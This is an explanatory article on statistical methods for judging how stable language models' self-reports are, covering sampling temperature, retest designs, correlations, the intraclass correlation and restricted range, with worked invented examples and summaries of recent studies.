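# Statistics for Measuring How Stable Language Models' Reports About Themselves Are

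## What is a stable self-report, and what data show it?

A language model is a program that writes text one word, or piece of a word, at a time, according to probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. It answers questions about itself the same way it answers any others. A self-report is a model's answer to a question about its own states, preferences, traits or abilities. For example, a model may write that it has no feelings, that it prefers some tasks to others, or that it tends to be cautious.

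Researchers often collect self-reports with questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. Pikuliak (2024), in *On Using Self-Report Studies to Analyze Language Models*, warned early on that this practice can easily produce false results. One difficulty is that a model may deny having preferences in one conversation and describe them in the next, or change its answer when the options are reordered. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) cites a study of an anxiety questionnaire in which only six of twelve models stayed acceptably consistent across alternate forms of the test and shuffled answer options.

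A claim that a self-report is stable must therefore specify what it is stable across. A model may give the same answer fifty times, then give a different one when the question is rephrased. Each kind of variation requires its own data, and the simplest kind comes from the way a model produces any answer.

### One answer is one draw

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token from that distribution, as Foster (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Mix?*, a study of whether models can randomise their choices. A one-word answer such as "no" is a single draw, and asking the question again in a new conversation produces a new draw.

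Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it has a certain trait, and the model answers "no" with probability 0.8 and "yes" with probability 0.2. If the researcher asks only once, they will record "yes" one time in five and may conclude that the model claims the trait. Two independent answers will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so about a third of repeat tests will seem to show a change in the model, although nothing about it has changed.

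Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token of that reasoning is sampled at random, so an early word can change the conclusion. When a model answers with a single token and its provider discloses the probabilities, a researcher can read the distribution of answers directly instead of sampling. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared the two methods for seven models. The average of 30 sampled ratings and the average implied by the probabilities correlated at .999 (a correlation of 1 is a perfect linear match). For most models the probabilities are unavailable, and researchers can estimate them only by repeated sampling.

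Temperature is the setting that controls how random each choice is. If a token has probability p_i at temperature 1, then at temperature T its probability becomes

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all candidate tokens. Take "no" at 0.9 and "yes" at 0.1. At temperature 2 the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25; at temperature 0.5 they are about 0.99 and 0.01. At zero the software simply takes the most probable token.

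Sampled answers show the same pattern. In one experiment in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026), a model was repeatedly asked to name the single best album. *The Dark Side of the Moon* made up 90% of the replies at temperature 0.8, 88% at 1.3 and 82% at 2.0. Temperature has little effect when one answer already has nearly all the probability. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) reports a model whose ratings of sentences barely changed between temperature 0 and temperature 2.0, with 20 samples per item at each setting.

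A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, attributes this to rounding in the computer's arithmetic, changes to the provider's machines, and unannounced model updates.

Researchers also cannot always set the temperature. For the newest commercial models, the provider decides how random the answers are. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, put 96 one-word questions to 105 models, then repeated them requesting temperature zero. The answers did not become less varied for 47 of the models, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. OpenRouter, which Parikh used to reach the models, states that the setting has no effect from Claude Opus 4.7 on. A developer in the forum thread *GPT-5 models* quotes an error message showing that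 a GPT-5 model accepts only a value of 1. The count of 47 may be somewhat high, because Parikh credited a model with obeying the setting only if its answers became measurably less varied, and a model that already repeats itself cannot pass that test.

### Items, runs, wordings and conditions

An item is one question or statement put to the model, such as "Do you have feelings?" or "I tend to agree with the person I am talking to." A run is one use of an item, or of a whole questionnaire, in a fresh conversation. A fresh conversation is needed because a model's earlier replies become part of the text that shapes its later ones. In *Don't Ask* (2026), the small model LLaMA 1B rated its wellbeing about 1.2 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 9, at the tenth turn of a conversation than at the first.

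A wording is one of several phrasings of an item that are meant to ask the same thing. A condition is a setting that the researcher holds fixed while collecting answers, such as the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the conversation starts), a framing, a model version or a temperature. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), which studies moral and other judgments about stories in several languages, counts an answer as a repeat only if the model, language, story, pair of concepts, question form, named term, answer instruction and order of options all stay the same.

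The data form a table with one row per item and one column per run, and each cell holds one answer. Contreras gave each of 25 models the same 300 items 30 times, which makes 25 tables of 300 rows by 30 columns. A second wording or condition adds another table of the same shape.

The meaning of a column depends on how the answers were collected. Contreras opened a new conversation for every item, so the label "run 3" is arbitrary. The third answer to one item is no more related to the third answer to the next item than to the seventh. If a model fills in a whole questionnaire within one conversation, the answers in a column belong together because they influenced one another.

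Pooling results across wordings can hide what the model does. Foster had models choose between two actions in a game and listed each action first in half of the prompts. When the payoffs gave no reason to prefer either action, Gemma 4, reasoning before it answered, chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Pooled over the two listing orders, its choices split exactly in half, so anyone who saw only the pooled figure would think it chose at random.

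In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) name the two sources of variation separately. They offered models a sure payment or a gamble, in an invented currency, and estimated the sure payment at which a model is indifferent between the two. "Sampling stability" is the standard deviation of that estimate when the prompt stays the same, and "perturbation stability" is the largest difference between estimates when the format or phrasing changes. For Claude Opus 5, the standard deviation was 0.31 units, while switching between showing the choices together and one at a time changed the estimate by 1.46 units. Three other recent models scored close to zero on nearly every measure. Larger figures mean a less stable model, although in one sentence Mikaelson and colleagues interpret Opus 5's larger figures as greater stability.

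### Categories, ratings and free text

Which statistics make sense depends on the kind of answer. When answers are categories, such as yes, no and unsure, a researcher can count matches between runs and correct the count for matches expected by chance, as kappa and alpha do. Entropy, which is zero when every answer is the same and grows as answers spread out, also needs only categories.

Ratings are points on a scale, for instance from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree", so a change from 4 to 5 is smaller than a change from 1 to 5. Correlations use the size of a change, and so does the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between items rather than between repeated answers to the same item. Some versions of kappa and alpha also count a large disagreement as worse than a small one.

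Stability is harder to measure in free text because two runs almost never produce the same sentences. The analyst first has to decide which replies mean the same thing. One method groups replies that entail each other (if either is true, so is the other) and then computes entropy over the groups. Another turns each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers, and measures the angle between embeddings.

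Researchers often convert one kind of answer into another. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, put 12 questions to a Gemini model 30 times each, in fresh conversations at temperature 0.7. Four of the questions asked for a report of subjective experience. They used a language model to compress each of those replies into a stance (affirms, denies, uncertain or depends) with a brief reason, so that differences in style would not be counted as differences in content. The stance alone would be categorical data. Any error in the compression enters the data.

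Forcing short answers from the start can also change the answers. Parikh required one word, then repeated the questions without that limit. "Oak" was the most common answer to "Name a tree" both times, at about the same rate, but the most common painter changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh. The format can matter even more for self-reports. Contreras wrote both rating items and four-option scenarios about the same tendencies, and the two formats ranked the 25 models in unrelated orders (mean correlation −.07).

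### Two invented data sets

Two small data sets will serve as worked examples throughout. Both are invented.

Set A consists of 100 yes/no items about a model, each put to it twice in the same wording and under the same condition.

| Set A (invented) | Run 2: yes | Run 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: yes | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Run 1: no | 2 | 94 | 96 |
| Total | 3 | 97 | 100 |

Set B consists of one item, put to the model 20 times under each of two wordings.

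| Set B (invented) | No | Unsure | Yes | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Wording 2 | 14 | 4 | 2 | 20 |

### Agreement, dispersion and shift

Agreement measures whether runs give the same answer to each item. In set A, the two runs match on 95 of 100 items, but 94 of those matches are "no" both times. Six items drew a "yes" at least once, and only one of them drew it in both runs. A model that gives a nearly identical denial to almost any question about itself would match itself nearly as often without distinguishing one item from another. The 95 matches therefore need to be compared with the chance baseline, which is the agreement to expect from answers that do not depend on the item.

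Dispersion is how widely the answers to a single item spread. Set A has only two answers per item, so it is almost useless for measuring dispersion. In set B, 90% of the answers are "no" under wording 1 and 70% are "no" under wording 2, so the answers spread more widely under wording 2. For a single item, counting matches between runs is another way to measure spread. Twenty runs form 190 pairs, of which 154 (81%) match under wording 1 and 98 (52%) match under wording 2. Agreement becomes a separate matter when there are many items, because a researcher can then check whether the answers depend on the item.

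Shift is a change in the distribution of answers between two wordings or two conditions. In set B, the answers seem to move somewhat away from "no", but the two extra "yes" answers under wording 2 are weak evidence by themselves. A model that answers "yes" with probability 0.1 under both wordings would produce no "yes" in 20 runs about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Parikh had the same problem when comparing the answers of 41 models in July 2026 with their answers two to three months later. The distributions differed by 0.031 bits, on a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical, but two random halves of the same answers already differed by 0.028 bits. The second figure is the noise floor, the average value of a statistic when only the draw of samples differs, and the apparent change over the summer barely exceeds it.

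Dispersion and shift can vary independently. Gemma 4's replies in Foster's game had no spread within either listing order but changed entirely between the two orders. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B chose between countries in five contexts of use, at temperatures from 0 to 0.8. Temperature hardly altered the overall ranking of the 15 countries, and differences between the contexts remained at every setting.

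Agreement statistics come from studies in which several people rate the same things, and here a run takes the place of a human rater. The substitution is imperfect because people differ from one another in lasting ways, whereas runs of one model under one condition are all draws from the same distribution. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* makes this point against treating a hundred samples as a hundred participants. For the same reason, high agreement between runs is not equivalent to agreement among independent raters.

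### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a measurement is when repeated. Validity is whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. Lin writes that "An unreliable instrument cannot be valid", but a reliable one can still be invalid. For example, Contreras found that models' self-ratings hardly changed between runs but did not closely match human judgments of how the models behaved.

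All the measures in the table below concern reliability.

| Measure | Aspect | Data it needs | What a researcher learns from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-retest correlation | Agreement | Ratings of many items in two runs | Whether items that score high in one run also score high in the other |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | Agreement | Ratings of many items in two or more runs | What share of the variance lies between items |
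| Observed agreement | Agreement | Categories for many items in two or more runs | How often two runs give the same answer to the same item |
| Kappa | Agreement | Categories for many items, usually in two runs | How far agreement exceeds the chance baseline |
| Alpha | Agreement | Categories or ratings in two or more runs; some answers may be missing | The same, with an option to count large disagreements more heavily |
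| Entropy | Dispersion | Categories for one item in many runs | How widely the answers spread |
| Semantic entropy | Dispersion | Free text for one item in many runs, and a method for grouping replies by meaning | How widely the meanings spread |
| Embedding similarity | Dispersion | Free text for one item in several runs, and a program that computes embeddings | How close the replies lie to one another on average |
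| Divergence | Shift | Categories, ratings or grouped free text, with many runs under each of two wordings or conditions | How far the distribution of answers moved |

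## What counts as a retest for a model without memory?

Psychologists check a questionnaire's reliability by giving it to the same people twice, often some weeks apart, and correlating the two sets of scores. If the gap is only a few minutes, people remember their answers and repeat them, and they are probably still in the same mood, so the scores agree for reasons unrelated to the trait being measured. If the gap is several years, the trait itself may have changed, so a low correlation is no longer evidence against the questionnaire. A high correlation over a sensible gap is evidence that something in the person lasted.

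These reasons for a gap do not apply when a language model answers in a fresh conversation. The model keeps nothing from the earlier conversation, and its parameters (the numbers set in training) do not change between uses. As long as the provider does not change the model, waiting a month has the same effect as waiting a second. Researchers do have to make sure that the conversation is fresh. Lin advises them to use the provider's programming interface (API) instead of chat websites, where memory features and custom instructions can carry information between sessions.

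When a model has no memory, its second answer is another draw from the same distribution, so the chance of a match depends only on the answer probabilities, as with the 0.68 in the earlier yes/no example. Lin therefore treats a retest of a model as a measurement of its response variance. If a model matches itself in 98% of such retests, nearly all the probability lies on one answer. This is not evidence of a lasting trait, because nothing had a chance to change between the two answers.

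Human retest figures are awkward to compare models against. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) uses them as its benchmark and concludes that models lack human stability, partly because the models' scores respond strongly to changes in the input. A human retest normally uses the same questions both times, so a model can miss the benchmark because its questions were reworded, when the people's were not.

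### Six kinds of retest

A researcher can learn more by changing something on purpose between the two administrations. The table starts with an exact repeat and ends with the changes that are hardest to control.

| What changes | Variation it adds | What high agreement allows a researcher to claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: same prompt, fresh conversation | Random choice of tokens | One answer dominates for this exact prompt |
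| Order of the items | Influence of earlier items and answers | Scores do not depend on the sequence of the questionnaire |
| Order of the answer options | Preference for a position or label | The model responds to what the options mean |
| Wording of the item | Sensitivity to phrasing | The answer holds across phrasings like those tried |
| Turn of the conversation | Influence of everything written so far | The answer holds in conversations of that kind and length |
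| Date or model version | Changes in the model, software or machines | Earlier results still apply to the model sold under that name |

Random sampling adds variation in every row, not just the first, so a researcher needs to repeat the same prompt to see how much of a difference comes from sampling alone.

High agreement in one row does not guarantee high agreement in another. In Foster's game, Gemma 4 gave the same answer every time until the options were swapped. Reordering the items cannot affect the answers if each item has its own conversation. Lin recommends testing several format changes, including option order, numeric versus alphabetic labels, and questions versus statements. Some studies combine many changes. The survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) describes one in which Huang and colleagues tested 2,500 configurations of instructions, items, languages, choice labels and order.

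Measured stability also depends on the unit of comparison. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on the same programming task. The overall success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements. Questionnaire totals can likewise stay stable while answers to individual items change.

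### Why temperature zero does not replace a retest

A second run at temperature zero can differ from the first, even though it should reproduce it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports 1,000 temperature-zero runs of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The runs produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

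The variation starts with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the sum. With three significant digits, 1230 + 4 rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1230 + 8, which rounds to 1240. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of addition. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same prompt can yield slightly different probabilities from one minute to the next. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

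The fix slows the model down. A test workload that took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of the Lab's two versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% after building the method into SGLang, a program for running models. Researchers who accept the slowdown can get exact repeats from a downloadable model on their own machines, but users of a commercial model depend on the provider to make exact repeats possible.

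The effect of rounding on a one-word self-report depends on how probable the word is. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities over 50 runs, using several models small enough for a single processor card, and found that rounding mattered mainly for tokens with a probability between about 0.1 and 0.9. This follows from how models turn scores into probabilities. With two candidate tokens, a small change δ in the difference between their scores changes the first token's probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ at p = 0.5 and about 0.01δ at p = 0.99.

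At temperature zero, rounding can flip an answer only if the top two candidates are nearly tied, so a stock denial with a probability of 0.99 is safe. Fu and colleagues point out that short answers are also safer than long ones, because they contain fewer tokens that rounding could change. A model that writes a long chain of reasoning before its "yes" or "no" loses that advantage.

Exact repeats would not establish that a model's answer is stable either. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.51 and "no" with probability 0.49. At temperature zero, barring rounding errors, it says "yes" every time. At temperature 1, two of its answers match only about half the time. The perfect agreement at temperature zero hides how close the model was to answering "no". Lin adds that using a temperature of zero does not test sensitivity to wording or model updates.

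Stored replies are another source of false agreement. If software between the researcher and the model saves each reply and returns it when the same request arrives again, the second run is a copy of the first. Lin writes that OpenAI and Anthropic did not do this at the time of writing, although researchers' own software and intermediary services may. Providers do store processed prompts to save computation, but this is harmless because the model still generates a new reply. Lin suggests switching reply storage off or adding a unique identifier to each prompt. An identifier changes the text slightly, so the retest no longer uses exactly the same prompt.

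### When the model can see its earlier answers

If a researcher asks the same question twice in one conversation, the model can simply repeat its first answer. Take the earlier model that matches itself 68% of the time in fresh conversations. Suppose that on the second asking it copies its first answer with probability c and otherwise draws afresh. The two answers then match with probability

c + (1 − c) × 0.68

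With c = 0.9 that is 0.97.

A model's earlier answers can also affect how it answers different items. A model that has rated itself as sociable may then rate itself as talkative to stay consistent. Lin warns that very high consistency among a questionnaire's items can be a sign that the model is building a coherent story instead of answering each item independently. But if the items come in a new order each time, earlier answers can push the same item's rating in different directions.

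### PERSIST

The largest study of these effects on personality questionnaires is PERSIST, which Tosato, Helbling and colleagues presented at the 2026 AAAI conference in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They used two questionnaires written for people, the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the 27-item Short Dark Triad, which covers Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Models rated each statement from 1 to 5, receiving the items one at a time in a single conversation with their earlier answers in view. The researchers shuffled the items into 250 random orders. For a separate experiment, a Qwen model wrote 100 paraphrases of each item, and two of the researchers checked and improved them.

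Most experiments ran at temperature zero, so the variation comes mainly from order and wording. The main measure is the standard deviation of a model's ratings of the same item across runs. It was lower for larger models, but Tosato and colleagues report values above 0.3 even for models with more than 400 billion parameters.

A model that rates an item 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, which few people would call unstable. But an average of 0.3 over many items could also arise if 85% of the items never moved and the other 15% were rated 1 in half the runs and 5 in the rest, for a standard deviation of 2 each, so the average alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart. Tosato and colleagues also note that large models give more extreme ratings, so some of their apparent steadiness may come from having less room to move at the end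 of the scale.

Leaving the earlier answers in view greatly increased variation in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters and reduced it in the four above. The large models may have anchored on their earlier answers, though the experiment cannot distinguish copying from a more settled response to the items. Paraphrasing added variation beyond that from shuffling in the four large models but had no reliable effect in the small ones. Tosato and colleagues also rewrote the items to suit a language model, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied about as much as before, which suggests that the instability doesn't come only from asking a model about human life.

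Answers varied more when models reasoned before answering, and in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models the variation grew with the amount of reasoning. Models wrote different justifications in different runs and ended with different ratings. Perplexity, a measure of how unsure a model is of the words it produces, mostly fell with reasoning, so a model can be confident at each step and still give a different rating in the next run. Reasoning models perform poorly at temperature zero, so Tosato and colleagues ran both conditions at 0.6 and still shuffled the items. The extra variation reflects both random sampling and order effects, and its size is not directly comparable with the figures from temperature zero.

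The abstract gives 25 open-source models, but the methods section lists 29, of which 27 have downloadable weights and two are Claude models. Without GPT-OSS and Claude, which were used only in the reasoning experiments, 25 remain. The comparisons between small and large models use 23, only four of them large. The methods section also restricts the two DeepSeek models to the reasoning experiments, although several figure legends list DeepSeek V3. If the methods section is right, the temperature-zero result for models above 400 billion parameters comes from Llama 3.1 405B alone.

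Some of the figures in circulation come from an earlier version of a paper by Tosato and colleagues. In that 2025 version, they reported standard deviations above 0.4 in the largest models and an average shift in scores of 20% of the scale from reordering alone. The AAAI version changes 0.4 to 0.3 and omits the 20% figure.

### Fifty fresh conversations and one long one

PERSIST compares answers given with and without a history of other questionnaire items. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compares fresh conversations with ordinary long ones. The researchers instructed seven models to play an adult with high, moderate or low symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), using three wordings of each instruction. They also included a default condition with no persona. In the first experiment, the model described a typical workday and filled in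 a 12-item ADHD scale scored from 0 to 36. The researchers repeated each combination of model, persona and wording 50 times in fresh conversations. In the second experiment, the model talked with a neutral partner for 18 turns and filled in the scale at turns 6, 12 and 18. The two experiments produced 3,473 and 1,370 conversations.

In fresh conversations, the assigned persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-reported scores. Persona, model and wording together left only 6.8% unexplained, which Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues interpret as strong stability. The 92.3% depends heavily on the choice of personas, whose average scores were 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0. If those averages had been half as far apart, with the same spread around each, persona would have accounted for about 75% of the variance.

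In the default condition, which is closer to a plain self-report, the models differed widely. Across 50 runs of the same prompt, the standard deviation was 0.88 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 6.28 for DeepSeek V3.2, whose scores ranged from 0 to 17.

Within the long conversations, average self-reports changed little between turns 6 and 18, by 0.2 points or less under each persona and by 0.4 in the default condition. But when three language models rated the text of the conversations without seeing the persona instructions, their average rating of the high-symptom persona fell from 17.5 to 14.0. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the models rating themselves still had the persona instruction in view. A model can get the right score by rereading its instructions, even when its behaviour in the conversation has drifted away from them.

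Without a persona, the average change was only 0.4, but some models' scores moved further in opposite directions. Between turns 6 and 18, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 12.4 to 15.6, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 16.3 to 13.8. These figures are rough, with about 20 conversations per model, but they support a claim of stability less well than the persona conditions do.

In the second experiment, differences between conversations accounted for 5.47% of the variance in self-reports, and 2.58% was unexplained. Conversations therefore accounted for about two thirds of the variance that remained after persona, model, wording and turn (5.47 / 8.05 = 0.68). Because answers within one conversation resemble one another this much, three of them provide much less information than answers from three separate conversations, and treating them as independent makes the estimate look more precise than it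 is.

The topic of the conversation can matter as well as its length. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) had models play fictional characters and real people, chat on different topics and then fill in a questionnaire about values. It measured whether the characters kept the same rank order on each value from one topic to another. Every model was less stable than people, even though the comparison favoured the models.

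### A later date

Waiting before a retest matters only because the provider may change something in the meantime. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that a company can release a new version under the same model name, and that OpenAI returns a code called the system fingerprint with each reply to help users notice such changes. An unchanged name is therefore weak evidence that the model is the same.

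Even an unchanged model returns slightly different probabilities for the same prompt from day to day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows this for GPT-4.1, whose probabilities fluctuated over two weeks when prompted with the single letter "x". The paper proposes treating each returned probability as a random draw and testing statistically whether two sets of draws come from the same distribution.

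Similarly, a change in self-reports between March and June counts only if it exceeds the noise floor, which here is the difference between two batches from the same day. For comparisons that have nothing to do with time, the aim is to keep the date from affecting the results. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of planning with language models, runs the methods it compares on the same day, uses a fixed version where the provider offers one, and repeats the work on a model with downloadable weights. Only the downloadable weights let other researchers run the same test on the same model years later.

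## What does a test-retest correlation hide?

Researchers usually compare ratings from two administrations of a questionnaire with a correlation, whatever they changed between the two. A correlation near 1 doesn't prove that a model's answers are stable, because it can occur even when every rating has changed. A model that hardly ever changes its answers can also have a low correlation.

### Pearson, rank and intraclass correlation

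Pearson's correlation, written r, measures how closely the points of a scatter plot follow a straight line. If item i gets the rating x_i in the first run and y_i in the second, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two runs, then

r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √[Σ(x_i − x̄)² × Σ(y_i − ȳ)²]

The formula for the correlation r subtracts each run's average and divides by each run's spread, so r does not depend on either. If a model rates three items 2, 3 and 4 in one run and 1, 3 and 5 in the next, r is exactly 1, although two of the three ratings changed.

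Spearman's rank correlation replaces each rating with its rank before applying Pearson's formula, so only the order of the items matters. Ratings of 1, 2 and 3 followed by 1, 2 and 5 give a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 1. Tied items share the average of their ranks. Long questionnaires with five-point scales produce many ties, so a one-point change can move an item past dozens of others.

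The intraclass correlation (ICC) is a share of variance, and it has two common forms:

consistency = V_items / (V_items + V_error)

absolute agreement = V_items / (V_items + V_runs + V_error)

V_items is the variance between items, V_runs is the variance between the averages of the runs, and V_error is the remaining variance. To estimate them from n items and k runs, an analyst computes the mean squares MS_items (k times the variance of the item averages), MS_runs (n times the variance of the run averages) and MS_error (the leftover sum of squares divided by (n − 1)(k − 1)). Then V_error = MS_error, V_items = (MS_items − MS_error)/k and V_runs = (MS_runs − MS_error)/n. For the ratings 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 5, V_items is 2 and V_error is 0.5, so the consistency ICC is 0.8, whereas r was 1.

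Papers often write the consistency form as ICC(3,1) or ICC(C,1), and the absolute form as ICC(2,1) or ICC(A,1). The final 1 means the ICC is for a single run. A k in its place means the ICC is for the average of k runs, which is always at least as reliable as a single run.

### What the correlation runs across

In a study of people, each point in the scatter plot is a person. A single model would supply only one point, so researchers make each point represent something else.

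| Each point is | What a high r means | What a high r does not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| One item, rated twice by one model | The model rates the same statements high and the same statements low each time | Every other model has the same pattern |
| One persona, played twice by one model | The model keeps the personas apart | The model's answers vary widely when it has no persona |
| One model, scored twice on one scale | The models keep their positions relative to one another | Answers to individual items change from run to run |

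In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires, totalling 157 items, five times in English and five times in Chinese. For each model and language, they correlated the runs with one another across items and computed the consistency ICC. Both figures were high for most models, with GPT-5.4 near the top and Kimi-K2 lower. *Elder-Sim* (2026), a platform on which language models play elderly people, uses the absolute-agreement ICC to check that its simulated people answer similarly when retested. Contreras worked across models, testing whether 25 of them kept their order on five scales.

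The choice can change the result a great deal within one study. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models. On three repeated items, pairs of answers matched exactly 70.5% of the time and had a pooled correlation of .550. When they averaged each model's answers over 35 repeated items and correlated the averages across models, r was .915. This correlation is higher partly because averaging removes most of the randomness of single answers.

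Averaging also explains part of the near-perfect stability that Contreras found. The correlations of .965 to .994 compare a model's average score over runs 1 to 15 with its average over runs 16 to 30. The Spearman–Brown formula converts the reliability R_k of an average of k runs into the reliability of one run, if the runs vary independently:

R_1 = R_k / (k − (k − 1)R_k)

With k = 15, .965 becomes about .65 and .994 becomes about .92. A researcher who gives the questionnaire once would therefore rank the models much less reliably than the published figures suggest, at least on the weakest scale.

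The same formula can reveal inconsistent figures. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026), a study of models that classify users' states, reports ICCs above .999 for the average of four runs and recommends the single-run ICC as more realistic for live systems. It also reports that single-run reliability was much lower for one Gemini model than for another, although their averaged ICCs were comparable. But a four-run ICC of .999 requires a single-run ICC of at least .996, so the single-run figures could not differ that much. One of the two sets of figures is probably mislabeled.

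### When every rating rises by one point

Suppose a model rates five statements about itself 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, and in a later run rates them 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. The model agrees more with every statement in the second run, yet Pearson's r, the rank correlation and the consistency ICC are all 1. The absolute-agreement ICC is 1.3 / (1.3 + 0.5) = 0.72, because it includes the variance between the two run averages (0.5) as well as the variance between items (1.3).

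Such differences are common when language models rate other models' replies. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), the consistency ICCs for ratings of empathy and helpfulness ran from .73 to .91, while the absolute-agreement ICCs ran from .29 to .74. The judges ordered the models similarly but used different parts of the scale. Each judge rated only nine models, and the confidence intervals were wide.

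Whether the shift matters for a self-report depends on the kind of retest. If each item gets a fresh conversation and nothing else changes, no run can average systematically higher than another. The two forms of the ICC then agree apart from sampling error, and Shao and colleagues lost little by choosing the consistency form for their repeated runs. If the retest uses a new wording, system prompt or model version, a general rise in the ratings is one of the most likely effects, and neither r nor the consistency ICC can detect it.

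### When the items hardly differ

Classical test theory, the standard theory of test scores, treats each rating as a true score plus random error. For a model, an item's true score can be the average rating over an unlimited number of runs. Reliability is then

true variance / (true variance + error variance)

The table varies how much the items differ while keeping the standard deviation (SD) of the error at 0.3, as in the earlier example of an item rated 4 nine times out of ten.

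| SD of the true scores | SD of the error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.96 |

A model that gives nearly the same rating to every statement about itself therefore looks less reliable than a model with strong likes and dislikes, even if their answers are equally noisy. Statisticians call this problem restricted range. Adding items with obvious answers to a questionnaire can also raise the correlation without making any answer more stable. The questionnaire that Shao and colleagues used includes statements about sadistic impulses, which most models reject, and statements about fairness, which most endorse. Pooling such items widens the spread of ratings and raises an item-level correlation.

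Set A, the invented table of 100 yes/no items, is an extreme case. The two runs agree on 95 items, but r is only 0.26 (with "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0) because almost every answer is "no". Kappa has the same problem.

The effect also appears in Contreras's data. "Deference", the tendency to stay in scope and withhold judgment, had the lowest cross-run correlation of the five scales, .965. It also had the smallest spread between models (SD 0.32), because every model scored below 2 out of 5. "Responsiveness", the tendency to adapt to the user and engage, had an SD of 0.66 and a correlation of .991. The error left in a 15-run average is about SD × √(1 − r), which is 0.06 points for both scales. The models therefore reported both traits about equally steadily, and the correlation for deference was lower because they differed less in it.

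Psychologists met this problem in tests of people. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) gave students well-known laboratory tasks twice, three weeks apart. In the flanker task, a person reports the direction of a central arrow while the symbols around it point the same way or the opposite way. Opposite arrows slow nearly everyone down. In the first study, the size of this slowdown had an ICC of .40, while the two reaction times used to calculate it had ICCs of .74 and .66. The slowdown had a smaller measurement error than the reaction times (15 milliseconds, against 24 and 32), but its ICC was low because people differed so little in it.

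Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, explains the paradox by how power and reliability depend on error variance and variance between people. The power to detect an effect increases as the sum of the two variances shrinks, while reliability depends on their ratio. An effect of the same size in everybody is therefore easy to detect but useless for ranking people. By the same reasoning, if nearly every model denied having feelings, that denial would be among the most reproducible findings about self-reports, but a correlation across models would make it look unstable.

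Restricted range also affects studies that use language models as judges. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 210 short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. Zhu measured reliability with KR-20, a coefficient for yes/no items that needs only one run. On the 180 answers with usable output, the judge got 4.72% of verdicts wrong and had a KR-20 of 0.5223. The correct verdicts had a KR-20 of 0.5231. Zhu then simulated judges with the same 4.72% error rate and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 rose from 0.007 for answers of equal underlying quality to 0.679 for the most varied set. A judge with 20% errors on the most varied set had about the same KR-20 (0.457) as one with 10% errors on a narrower set (0.451).

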